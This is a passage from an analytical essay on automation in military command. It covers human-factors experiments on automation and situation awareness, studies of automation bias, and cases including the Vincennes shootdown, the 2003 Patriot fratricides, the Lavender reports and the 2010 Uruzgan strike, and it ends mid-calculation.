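Endsley's next major experiment, with the engineer David Kaber, complicates this. Thirty students played a computer game in which coloured boxes of different sizes drifted towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Endsley and Kaber broke the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and compared ten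 ways of dividing these tasks between student and computer.

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to continue without it. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students benefited most when the computer implemented their choices, but only while it worked. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, report that people recovered worse from a failure when the automation had taken over implementation. Students who had queued up boxes for the computer to deal with, for example, recovered poorly. Kaber and Endsley think this was because the students were busy with future targets when the automation failed. A commander who spends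 the day approving the next day's strikes is in a somewhat similar position.

Unlike the navigation experiment, this one found that students understood the state of the game better when the computer did some or all of the selecting, even under full automation, than when they did everything by hand. Selecting by hand had apparently taken time they could otherwise have spent watching the game. Bainbridge mentions a study of pilots with similarly mixed results. With the autopilot on, the pilots reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather and other abnormal outside conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

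Automation may reduce comprehension when people had time to think anyway, and improve it when they were overloaded. That would reconcile the two experiments, though neither tested it directly. The game also shows that people can understand a situation well and still be slow to take over. When the computer both chose the strategy and carried it out, students understood the game well but were among the slowest to recover.

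### Pooling eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and used Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure always rose with more automation, −1 if it always fell, and 0 if there was no pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
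|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked but make failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation also tended to reduce workload, though this result just missed statistical significance.

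These figures are averages over experiments with quite different results. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven, did not change in four, and rose in two, one of which was the game with the boxes. Tau also does not measure the size of a loss. It would be −1 whether people took one second or one hour longer to recover at each higher level of automation.

The best-known finding comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The tau for performance after a breakdown was about −0.9, and Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people should keep some part in choosing the action if they may need to take over. But the paper's table of results gives a figure for performance after a breakdown in only two of the six experiments. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who worked together on the meta-analysis, had also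 helped to write up both. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), found that people had trouble returning to manual work with the most highly automated aid. The advice is sensible, but two experiments from one research group are weak support for a general rule.

### Professionals and recent AI systems

Students learning a game for an afternoon may not behave like professionals with years of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that fourteen of the eighteen experiments used only students. One of the other four tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation on anything it measured, including recovery after a breakdown. Another found that airline pilots did better with more automation, but it reports no figure for recovery.

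The same paper includes early results from Jamieson and Skraaning's own test, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. More automation of the operators' procedures did not change their routine performance or workload, and it raised their situation awareness. In 2020 they published the full study as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested their claim. They have a point, because if the extra automation brought no benefit in normal running, the study could not show whether such a benefit leads to losses later. But the burden of proof is now on those who expect experts to lose track as students did, since hardly anyone has shown this happening to experts in realistic conditions.

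The dispute has had little effect on how people design systems. Johnson (2025), a conference paper on human-centred industry, still treats the trade-off as clearly established and cites the 2014 meta-analysis as support.

Newer evidence about AI mostly concerns loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or in how busy the doctors were could account for some of the fall. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is large for specialists.

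In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks using an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers who used the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since the developers who asked for explanations kept doing some of the thinking. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

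The doctors took advice from AI and the developers handed work to it, but neither group monitored it running a long process. Their results are evidence about the skills a supervisor needs, but not direct evidence about whether he will notice a failure.

### From the control room to headquarters

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated weapon release, and people responded faster to a monitoring task when the system was partly automated than when it was fully automated. A corps commander's work is very different because he never had manual control, has days where an operator has minutes, and has a staff. None of the experiments described here tested anyone in that position, so what follows is inference.

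A general never had an operator's skill at the controls, but he could lose the judgement about targets, routes and reserves that he acquired by doing the work himself in junior posts. The Polish result suggests that this sort of judgement can decline within months. But those doctors were examining patients all the time, whereas a general may not have planned a strike himself for ten years before any software arrived. Promotion may therefore have weakened his judgement already.

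Bainbridge's worry about the next generation seems to carry over better. If twenty people with the Maven system can do work that took 2,000 in 2003, far fewer young officers will learn to choose targets by doing it themselves. Today's generals can judge a program's list against their memory of making such lists, but their successors may only ever have approved them, which would put them in much the same position as the developers who had the assistant write their code. An army might make up for some of this with exercises, provided that officers found out afterward whether they had chosen well.

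Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. This applies to the officer who watches a radar screen or an alert queue at night, and whose reports the general depends on. It hardly applies to the general, who spends the day reading and arguing with people. Headquarters can relieve the watch officer every half hour if it has enough officers.

Commanders also need a running picture of the situation, but theirs can take longer to build. A plant operator needs up to half an hour, and a general returning from a week's leave may need a day or two. How much this delay matters depends on how much happens in the meantime. In a slow campaign, the general can take the two days. At the 75 strikes an hour reported for the first hours of Operation Epic Fury, his forces would carry out 3,600 strikes in that time. He could stop the strikes until he caught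 up, as an operator can shut down some plants, but he could not stop an enemy offensive. In that respect an offensive is more like an aircraft in flight, which Bainbridge mentions as a process that nobody can simply switch off.

A general's staff helps him if someone on it still understands the situation. An operations officer who has been working through the targets all week can tell him in ten minutes what he has missed. But if the staff have only been watching the same screen he has, asking them won't help him. Bainbridge makes this point about control rooms, where an operator who only monitors is supposed to call someone more senior when something goes wrong, but that person is out of practice too. An army has many more levels of command than a control room, and a fault could pass up through several of them without reaching anyone who has done the work recently.

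Staff also repair faults that fall outside their assigned duties. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions that the designers did not imagine. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software that the pilots did not know existed pushed the nose down and left them little chance. More practice at ordinary flying might not have saved them. Similarly, an experienced staff could be helpless if an update changed how a program ranked its targets and nobody told them.

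Passive processing is the hardest explanation to judge. Generals have always accepted plans that other people made, and if that alone destroyed comprehension, no commander with a good staff would ever have understood a battle. The explanation predicts that some ways of accepting a plan are worse than others. A general who says what he wants, hears three proposals and criticizes each in detail does much of the work that Endsley and Kiris's unaided navigators did, while one who receives a ranked list with the top entry highlighted does very little of it. Bainbridge wondered whether a display so clear that the operator didn't have to think would teach him less about the plant, and the same might be true of a very good briefing. But many generals are overloaded, like the students with too many boxes, and a machine that took over some of their choices might help them understand more.

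An army could test this in an exercise. For three days, software would build the plans at one headquarters while a second headquarters planned by hand. On the fourth day, the army would withdraw the software without warning and see which commander noticed sooner that the enemy had changed plans.

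## Accepting what the machine says

A commander may have the skill, time and data to check a machine's advice and still not check it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without adequate checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it does not flag. An officer makes an error of commission if he approves a strike on a school because a program ranked it as the top target, even though a photograph on his screen shows children in the yard. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a column of tanks because the program raised no alarm.

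Complacency is a habit of watching a machine too little because it has usually worked. An officer who stopped looking at the photographs in March is complacent throughout April, even if the program makes no mistakes that month. He shows automation bias when he relies on the program's answer instead of evidence he could have consulted. Researchers don't always separate the two, since complacent people are likely to make errors of omission, which are also a form of automation bias.

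Sensible reliance can look the same as bias from outside. Eisenhower did not redo Stagg's forecast, and he would have been right to rely on it even if the weather had then turned bad, so a bad outcome doesn't prove bias. Reliance is sensible when the amount of checking suits the adviser's record, the harm a mistake could do and the effort a check would take.

### Students who ignored their gauges

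The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the 1990s with NASA's support, using a task in which a check was easy and always gave the right answer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on part of this work, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and press other buttons when gauges went into the red.

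Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
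|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (from the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall. But they missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed almost none. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about two times in three, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

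On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. But students who thought it had failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more.

With the aid, they got about eleven more answers right on the 88 events and about six fewer right on the other twelve. If each mistake on the twelve had done twice as much harm as a mistake on the 88, they would have been better off without it. An average score isn't enough to decide whether an army should use a targeting program, because bombing the wrong house is much worse than missing one target among many.

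In a second experiment, Skitka's team compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps because that person also had multiplication problems to do. This suggests that a headquarters may not solve the problem by requiring a second signature. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives did not help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

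### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

Soldiers might resist bad advice better than students do, since armies train them for decisions that can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which ran the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

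Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time.

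Those percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those where the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. (The cadets should have played about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 such rounds, and the researchers counted 516.) For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did much better, but their error rate was about twice the headline figure.

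Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. But they counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. That seems to include people who were already right, so the figure is a poor measure of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which suggests that some apparent automation bias is a general readiness to take advice. They changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6% otherwise). It was reasonable to trust a tested adviser more, although in the experiment the testing had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

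It's unclear how much West Point's training explains the difference, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. The adviser was wrong half the time, but an army would presumably buy a program that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate.

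A planning staff has more than ten seconds, but it can also stick to a machine's first answer. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team asked a generative AI system for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about half an hour into the game, but one of them still objected that "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one remark in one game can't show how common the problem is. Still, this player deferred to the machine despite having plenty of time to think, and after the team had noticed the flaw.

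### The *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

Military accidents that people blame on trust in machines can have other causes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines his report with his superiors' comments.

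| Time (GMT) | What the aircraft was doing | What happened on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | It takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also uses, and radar detects it 47 nautical miles away. | The crew have been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. |
| 6.50 | It is sending a civilian identification code. | An operator picks up a military code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and announces an F-14 fighter. A gun jams. |
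| 6.51 | It is 28 miles away. | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away. |
| 6.52 | It climbs through 10,000 feet. | It reaches 20 miles and has answered no warnings, but Rogers holds his fire. |
| 6.53 | It is about 15 miles away and still climbing. | A petty officer reports that it is descending. Rogers decides to fire. |
| 6.54 | It is at 13,500 feet. | Two missiles hit it eight miles from the ship. |

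The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the petty officer's reports without looking, and later said he'd had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude. The ship had just made a turn so sharp that books fell off the desks. A medical team suggested that the petty officer might have been so sure of an attack that his mind rejected information that did not fit, a pattern they called "scenario fulfillment".

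Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because Rogers also knew that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for him and had not answered. Crowe thought Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and Crist thought he had under a minute for the final choice.

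The officers believed one another when the machine could have corrected them, so this was not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite it as algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner, but the inquiry contradicts this. Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, and the adviser never looked at the altitude on his console, so he did not distrust it.

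The Naval History and Heritage Command's later account, *The Fog of War*, gives the machine a larger role. In this version, Rogers asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. The jet was descending, so the answer he received was correct but described the wrong aircraft. This would explain at least some of the false reports, for which Fogarty's team never found a satisfactory explanation. In those cases, nobody would have misread the number on the screen, but the crew still failed to check that it belonged to the aircraft they meant to shoot down.

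The clearest case of deference to a machine was on another ship, the frigate USS *Sides*. Its captain, David Carlson, could see on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, and he judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell Rogers, because he assumed Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than he had.

The mistake then reached Washington. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe was not under fire, but he too was relying on what the ship had reported.

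### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the first error came from the machine. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on 22 March when an American Patriot battery shot it down and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the order of events but few exact times:

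1. The Tornado begins to descend towards its base, at the height and speed that the procedures require.
2. The battery's crew are watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer labels the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shows it coming straight at them.
3. They send an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. There is no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment has lost power without warning its pilot.
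4. They have about one minute to decide, and they fire.

The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the British board of inquiry thought the army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.

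Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, but the Patriot crew had no comparable way to check the computer's classification. The army had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement, so it would be unfair to blame their decision on bias alone. They could have waited, and the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting might have killed them if a real missile had been coming.

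On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Public accounts differ on whether anyone approved the shot. According to the case's heading in the AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), someone had. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that the crew had only been told to make their launchers ready, and that the system, which was in automatic mode, fired by itself. If Scharre is right, no one gave the approval that was meant to prevent a mistaken launch.

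The army later acknowledged that the crews' preparation had been too narrow. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing that says Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed for situation awareness "have atrophied". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and badly suited to this war. The board recommended giving operators more control.

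The board also reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,000, which sounds like a very low error rate. But the crews fired at eleven things in all, and two of those were friendly:

2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%

An officer who sees "missile" on his screen needs to know how often such alarms are wrong. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of them can be wrong even if the system rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

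### What is known about Lavender

Rogers had a few minutes to decide, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described officers who reportedly chose to decide in seconds. His article in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts *The Guardian* also published. These six said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

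According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, and the army then allowed wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a lecture in February 2023, a senior officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit had described a machine-learning tool that searched for people who resembled known members of Hamas. The lecture makes the broad denial harder to accept, though it doesn't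 show how the army used Lavender that autumn.

Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They make the point in a footnote, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, but do not set out the evidence. Nobody outside the Israeli military seems to have published records of how long the checks took. The military described its rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be largely true. It is fairly clear that Israel used software to help find people to attack, but the figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10% still rest mainly on the unnamed officers' accounts.

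### Whether a quick approval is control

Critics of systems that recommend decisions for human approval say that approving a recommendation without the time or means to check it is not control. Their opponents can reply that a quick check is enough if the machine's error rate is known and low. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers catch one error in five and never reject a sound recommendation, they will approve 980 recommendations, 80 of them wrong.

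wrong recommendations approved: 100 × 0.8 = 80

share of approved recommendations that are wrong: 80 ÷ (900 + 80) = 8.2%

The reviewers have stopped 20 mistakes, which matters a great deal to the people concerned, but have lowered the error rate among accepted recommendations only from 10% to 8.2%. If they also rejected one in five of the sound recommendations, that rate would be 10% again.

More reviewers would help only if they noticed different things. If each independently caught a fifth of the remaining mistakes, eleven reviewers would reduce the 100 mistakes to fewer than ten. But if 20 of the 100 mistakes involve women carrying a listed man's phone, and every reviewer checks only whether the target is a man, the first reviewer would catch those 20 and any additional reviewers would catch none of the other 80.

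If only 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the same reviewers catch two of the ten mistakes and approve the other eight. That is a tenth of the 80 they approved before, but nearly all the improvement comes from the better program. The reply therefore supports trusting a program with a low error rate more than it supports the idea that quick checks work.

The army also needs to know the error rate for the recommendations it is acting on. Checking a random sample of 400 names would measure a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points, if the inspectors could tell who was really a militant. But the result would not apply to names the army added later by accepting weaker evidence. If 10% of the first 1,000 names were wrong and 30% of the next 1,000 were wrong, the error rate for the combined list would be 20%, while people still quoted 10%.

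Even a low error rate may not excuse a quick check when there is time for a slower one. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty officers working ten hours a day could finish in a month. An army that can spare twenty officers can't easily claim that the list was too long for slower checks. It might have a better excuse if the targets would have moved before officers could check their names.

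The critics are right that the person who approves each name has formal control but hardly any effective control if he cannot tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. However, someone else may have had effective control earlier. The US Army could have narrowed the criteria a Patriot used to recognise missiles months before any crew had one minute to decide. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the commanders who set the required level of confidence had far more control over whom the Israeli army attacked than the officers who approved the names.

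## Live video and networks: seeing more without understanding more

A commander who doesn't trust a program's list of targets can ask to see a target for himself. Drones now send live video to headquarters, and digital maps show where each unit is, so he no longer has to choose, as Fuller's generals did, between watching the front and staying by the telephone. In the 1990s some American officers expected such technology to remove most of the disadvantages of distance.

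### The promise of network-centric warfare

*Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) gave this hope its best-known form. Arthur Cebrowski, a vice admiral in the US Navy, and John Garstka, who worked for the Joint Staff, argued that a force whose units all shared the same up-to-date information could coordinate itself without waiting for orders. They called this self-synchronization. Cebrowski told GCN (1998), a trade paper on government computing, that complex operations work best when people organize them from the bottom up, but that commanders tended to direct them from the top down.

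The military communications association AFCEA reproduces the argument as the Defense Department put it to Congress in 2001. It has four steps:

1. A networked force shares more information.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives units a shared awareness of the situation.
3. Units with shared awareness can coordinate themselves and act faster.
4. Missions therefore become much more effective.

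The first step is mostly engineering, but the other three are empirical claims about people and war. In Endsley's terms, a network can give everyone the same facts, but each person still has to work out what they mean. The third step also assumes that senior officers, who can see the same picture, will leave their juniors alone to act on it. *Enablers of Self-Synchronization for Network-Centric Operations* (Kleinman, Hocevar and colleagues, 2001) lists a clearly stated commander's intent and careful rules of engagement, which a network does not supply, among the organizing principles of self-synchronization.

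Some good evidence supported the theory. In simulated combat during a US Air Force trial in the mid-1990s, F-15 pilots whose screens showed one another's radar tracks shot down about two and a half times as many opponents per loss as pilots who had only voice radio. But a fighter pilot who knows where every aircraft is, and which side it is on, has most of the information he needs. A commander learns much less from the position of a truck in a village.

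Cebrowski and Garstka also relied on examples from business, such as Walmart, whose suppliers could see what its tills had sold. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objected that an enemy has every reason to disguise what he is doing, unlike a supplier, who has no reason to disguise what customers are buying.

If he succeeds, a network can spread the mistake to every unit at once. The units' reports would then agree without confirming one another, like those of the scouts who only repeated what another scout had told them.

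*Fixing the Information Faucet* (Bolton, 2020) describes how the idea had turned out two decades later. Bolton, a US Army major, complains that the army's digital maps show a unit's own vehicles and almost nothing of the enemy, yet lead headquarters to claim situational awareness. He cites a senior officer at a training centre who said that units understood more in their first 72 hours, with paper maps and radios, than after setting up their digital systems. That is one officer's impression, and Bolton's own survey of 60 people was informal. Some of his complaints are about clumsy software, which the army could fix without giving up the idea.

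### Earlier warnings

In Vietnam, commanders got an overview from helicopters. Van Creveld describes a company commander in a firefight whose battalion, brigade and division commanders circled above him at increasing heights, all radioing him for an explanation of what was happening. From the air, they could see where the company was in relation to roads and other units, and could send it help. But trees hid much of the fighting, so they had to ask the company commander about it, and he had to answer under fire.

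Lieutenant Christopher Abel of the US Coast Guard argued in 1990 that satellites had extended this kind of supervision across the world. He thought that officers become timid when they know Washington can overrule them from 6,000 miles away, and that those who never decide anything alone will make their beginner's mistakes later, when more is at stake. In one of his examples, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was directing a navy boat in Beirut by microphone from the Pentagon when a junior officer at the back of the room shouted, "You can't do that!" The officer happened to know the harbour, and the boat was heading for water that was too shallow at low tide. Rumsfeld had authority without local knowledge, but the officer who corrected him was also in the Pentagon.

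Abel also expected messages to overwhelm centralized command. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British flagship *Hermes* handled about 800 printed messages a day, which would take over thirteen hours to read at a minute each. A year later, Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the American invasion of Grenada, flooded his superiors with reports so that they would spend their energy reading them, "not telling me what to do". Abel credits success in Grenada and Panama partly to restraint in Washington, but American forces were far stronger than their opponents in both places and would probably have won anyway.

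Many officers concluded that better information had won the 1991 Gulf War. DiNardo and Hughes (1995), in *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare*, replied that data become information only when somebody interprets them, and that people interpret them badly. At Chancellorsville in 1863, the Union general Joseph Hooker knew as much about Robert E. Lee's movements as Lee knew about his, but he mistook Lee's march around the Union flank for a retreat. DiNardo and Hughes also thought that every improvement in communications tempts superiors to interfere, and cited Moltke's remark that the most unfortunate commander is one with "a telegraph wire attached to his back".

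Better collection didn't always produce the facts, either. DiNardo and Hughes note that the coalition, despite its satellites and aircraft, probably never destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers.

### Generals who watch the video

By the time of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a general could watch the same live video as a drone's operator. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) argues that the network's advocates had expected it to decentralize command, but that it had mostly done the opposite. A four-star general proudly told Singer that he had spent two hours watching a compound by drone before ordering a strike on it and choosing the size of the bomb. While a special forces captain was hunting an insurgent in Iraq, a brigadier general four levels above him radioed from Baghdad to tell him where to put individual soldiers. Three senior commanders gave a Marine officer in Afghanistan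 different orders. One told him to seize a town fifty miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base.

These stories show that senior officers sometimes did this, but not how often. They come largely from interviews, and subordinates are more likely to remember a general who interfered than one who left them alone. Singer's account doesn't suggest that the four-star general was wrong about the compound. Singer's better objection is that nobody was doing the general's job while he did a junior officer's. A corps commander who had to approve forty strikes a day could not spend two hours on each, because that would take eighty hours.

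### Why watching feels like being there

A general who reads a report knows that somebody wrote it, and can wonder whether the writer was frightened or wanted a promotion. Live video has no obvious author and shows events as they happen, so the viewer feels that he is seeing them for himself. He may forget that somebody chose where to point the camera, and that he can't see what lies outside the picture, hear what people are saying or ask them where they are going.

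Live video also draws a commander's attention to whatever it shows. In Operation Anaconda, a battle against Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan in 2002, officers as far away as Florida and the Pentagon watched drone footage and telephoned the headquarters on the ground with questions and suggestions. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated the division's supporting fire, told Singer that such video tends to "seduce" commanders into neglecting what they can't see, which is often more important. Some commanders who watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain mistook them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there.

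A digital map can mislead in a similar way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks, the overall commander, saw no Iraqi units near several of his own on the map and concluded that his units were idle. He reportedly berated the commander of his land forces. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against militia groups too small to have their own symbols on the map. Like the summaries on the invented corps commander's screen, the map filtered out information, and Franks assumed there were no enemies where it showed none.

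### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a US Special Forces team and about thirty Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called on Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship saw three vehicles driving towards the village.

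In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, Holder (2021) uses transcripts that the US military released with its investigation to reconstruct what followed.

| Time | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | The gunship's crew cannot tell whether the vehicles are hostile. | The team's air controller starts to arrange fire in front of the vehicles to disrupt their journey. The gunship's crew ask for a Predator drone, which has a better camera. |
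| 5.40 | There is a scuffle beside one vehicle. | The Predator's crew report a possible use of human shields. |
| About 6.00 | The passengers get out and pray. | The drone's pilot says, "This is definitely it, this is their force." |
| The next few hours | The vehicles drive west, away from the village. | The movement is "flanking" or "tactical manoeuvring". |
| 8.46 | The vehicles are 21 km from the village. | Two helicopters arrive and destroy all three. |
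| By 8.52 | The survivors have made no attempt to leave. | Someone reports women in the wreckage. |
| By 9.11 | | Someone reports children. |

The passengers were Hazaras, members of a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety. Elders from their villages counted 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16. Nobody found any weapons, although the drone's crew had reported three rifles and the image analysts had agreed.

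The ground force commander, who was with the team near Khod, had the authority to order a strike. He depended on the Predator's crew, at an air base in Nevada, who described the video to his air controller by radio. The crew wanted a strike but could not order one, and they seem to have been surprised when it came. Image analysts in Florida were watching the same video. More than once they reported children near the vehicles, but the crew disputed this, and after some negotiation the description was changed to "adolescents". The controller remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

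Two command posts in Afghanistan, one run by Special Forces and one by conventional forces, were responsible for analysing what the drone crew reported. According to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, commanders believed that the convoy was carrying fighters to reinforce the Taliban in the village. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going, although a camera had been following them for nearly four hours.

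The people in Nevada and Florida saw the same video over the network but disagreed about what it showed, and the man who had to decide heard an account that left out most of their disagreement.

Much of what the crew saw could not have told them whether the passengers were insurgents. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the odds were even at the start, and consider how likely each observation would be if the passengers were insurgents and if they were civilians. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio by which to multiply the odds:

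they stop to pray at dawn: 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

most of them seem to be men: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

they drive away from the fighting for hours: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

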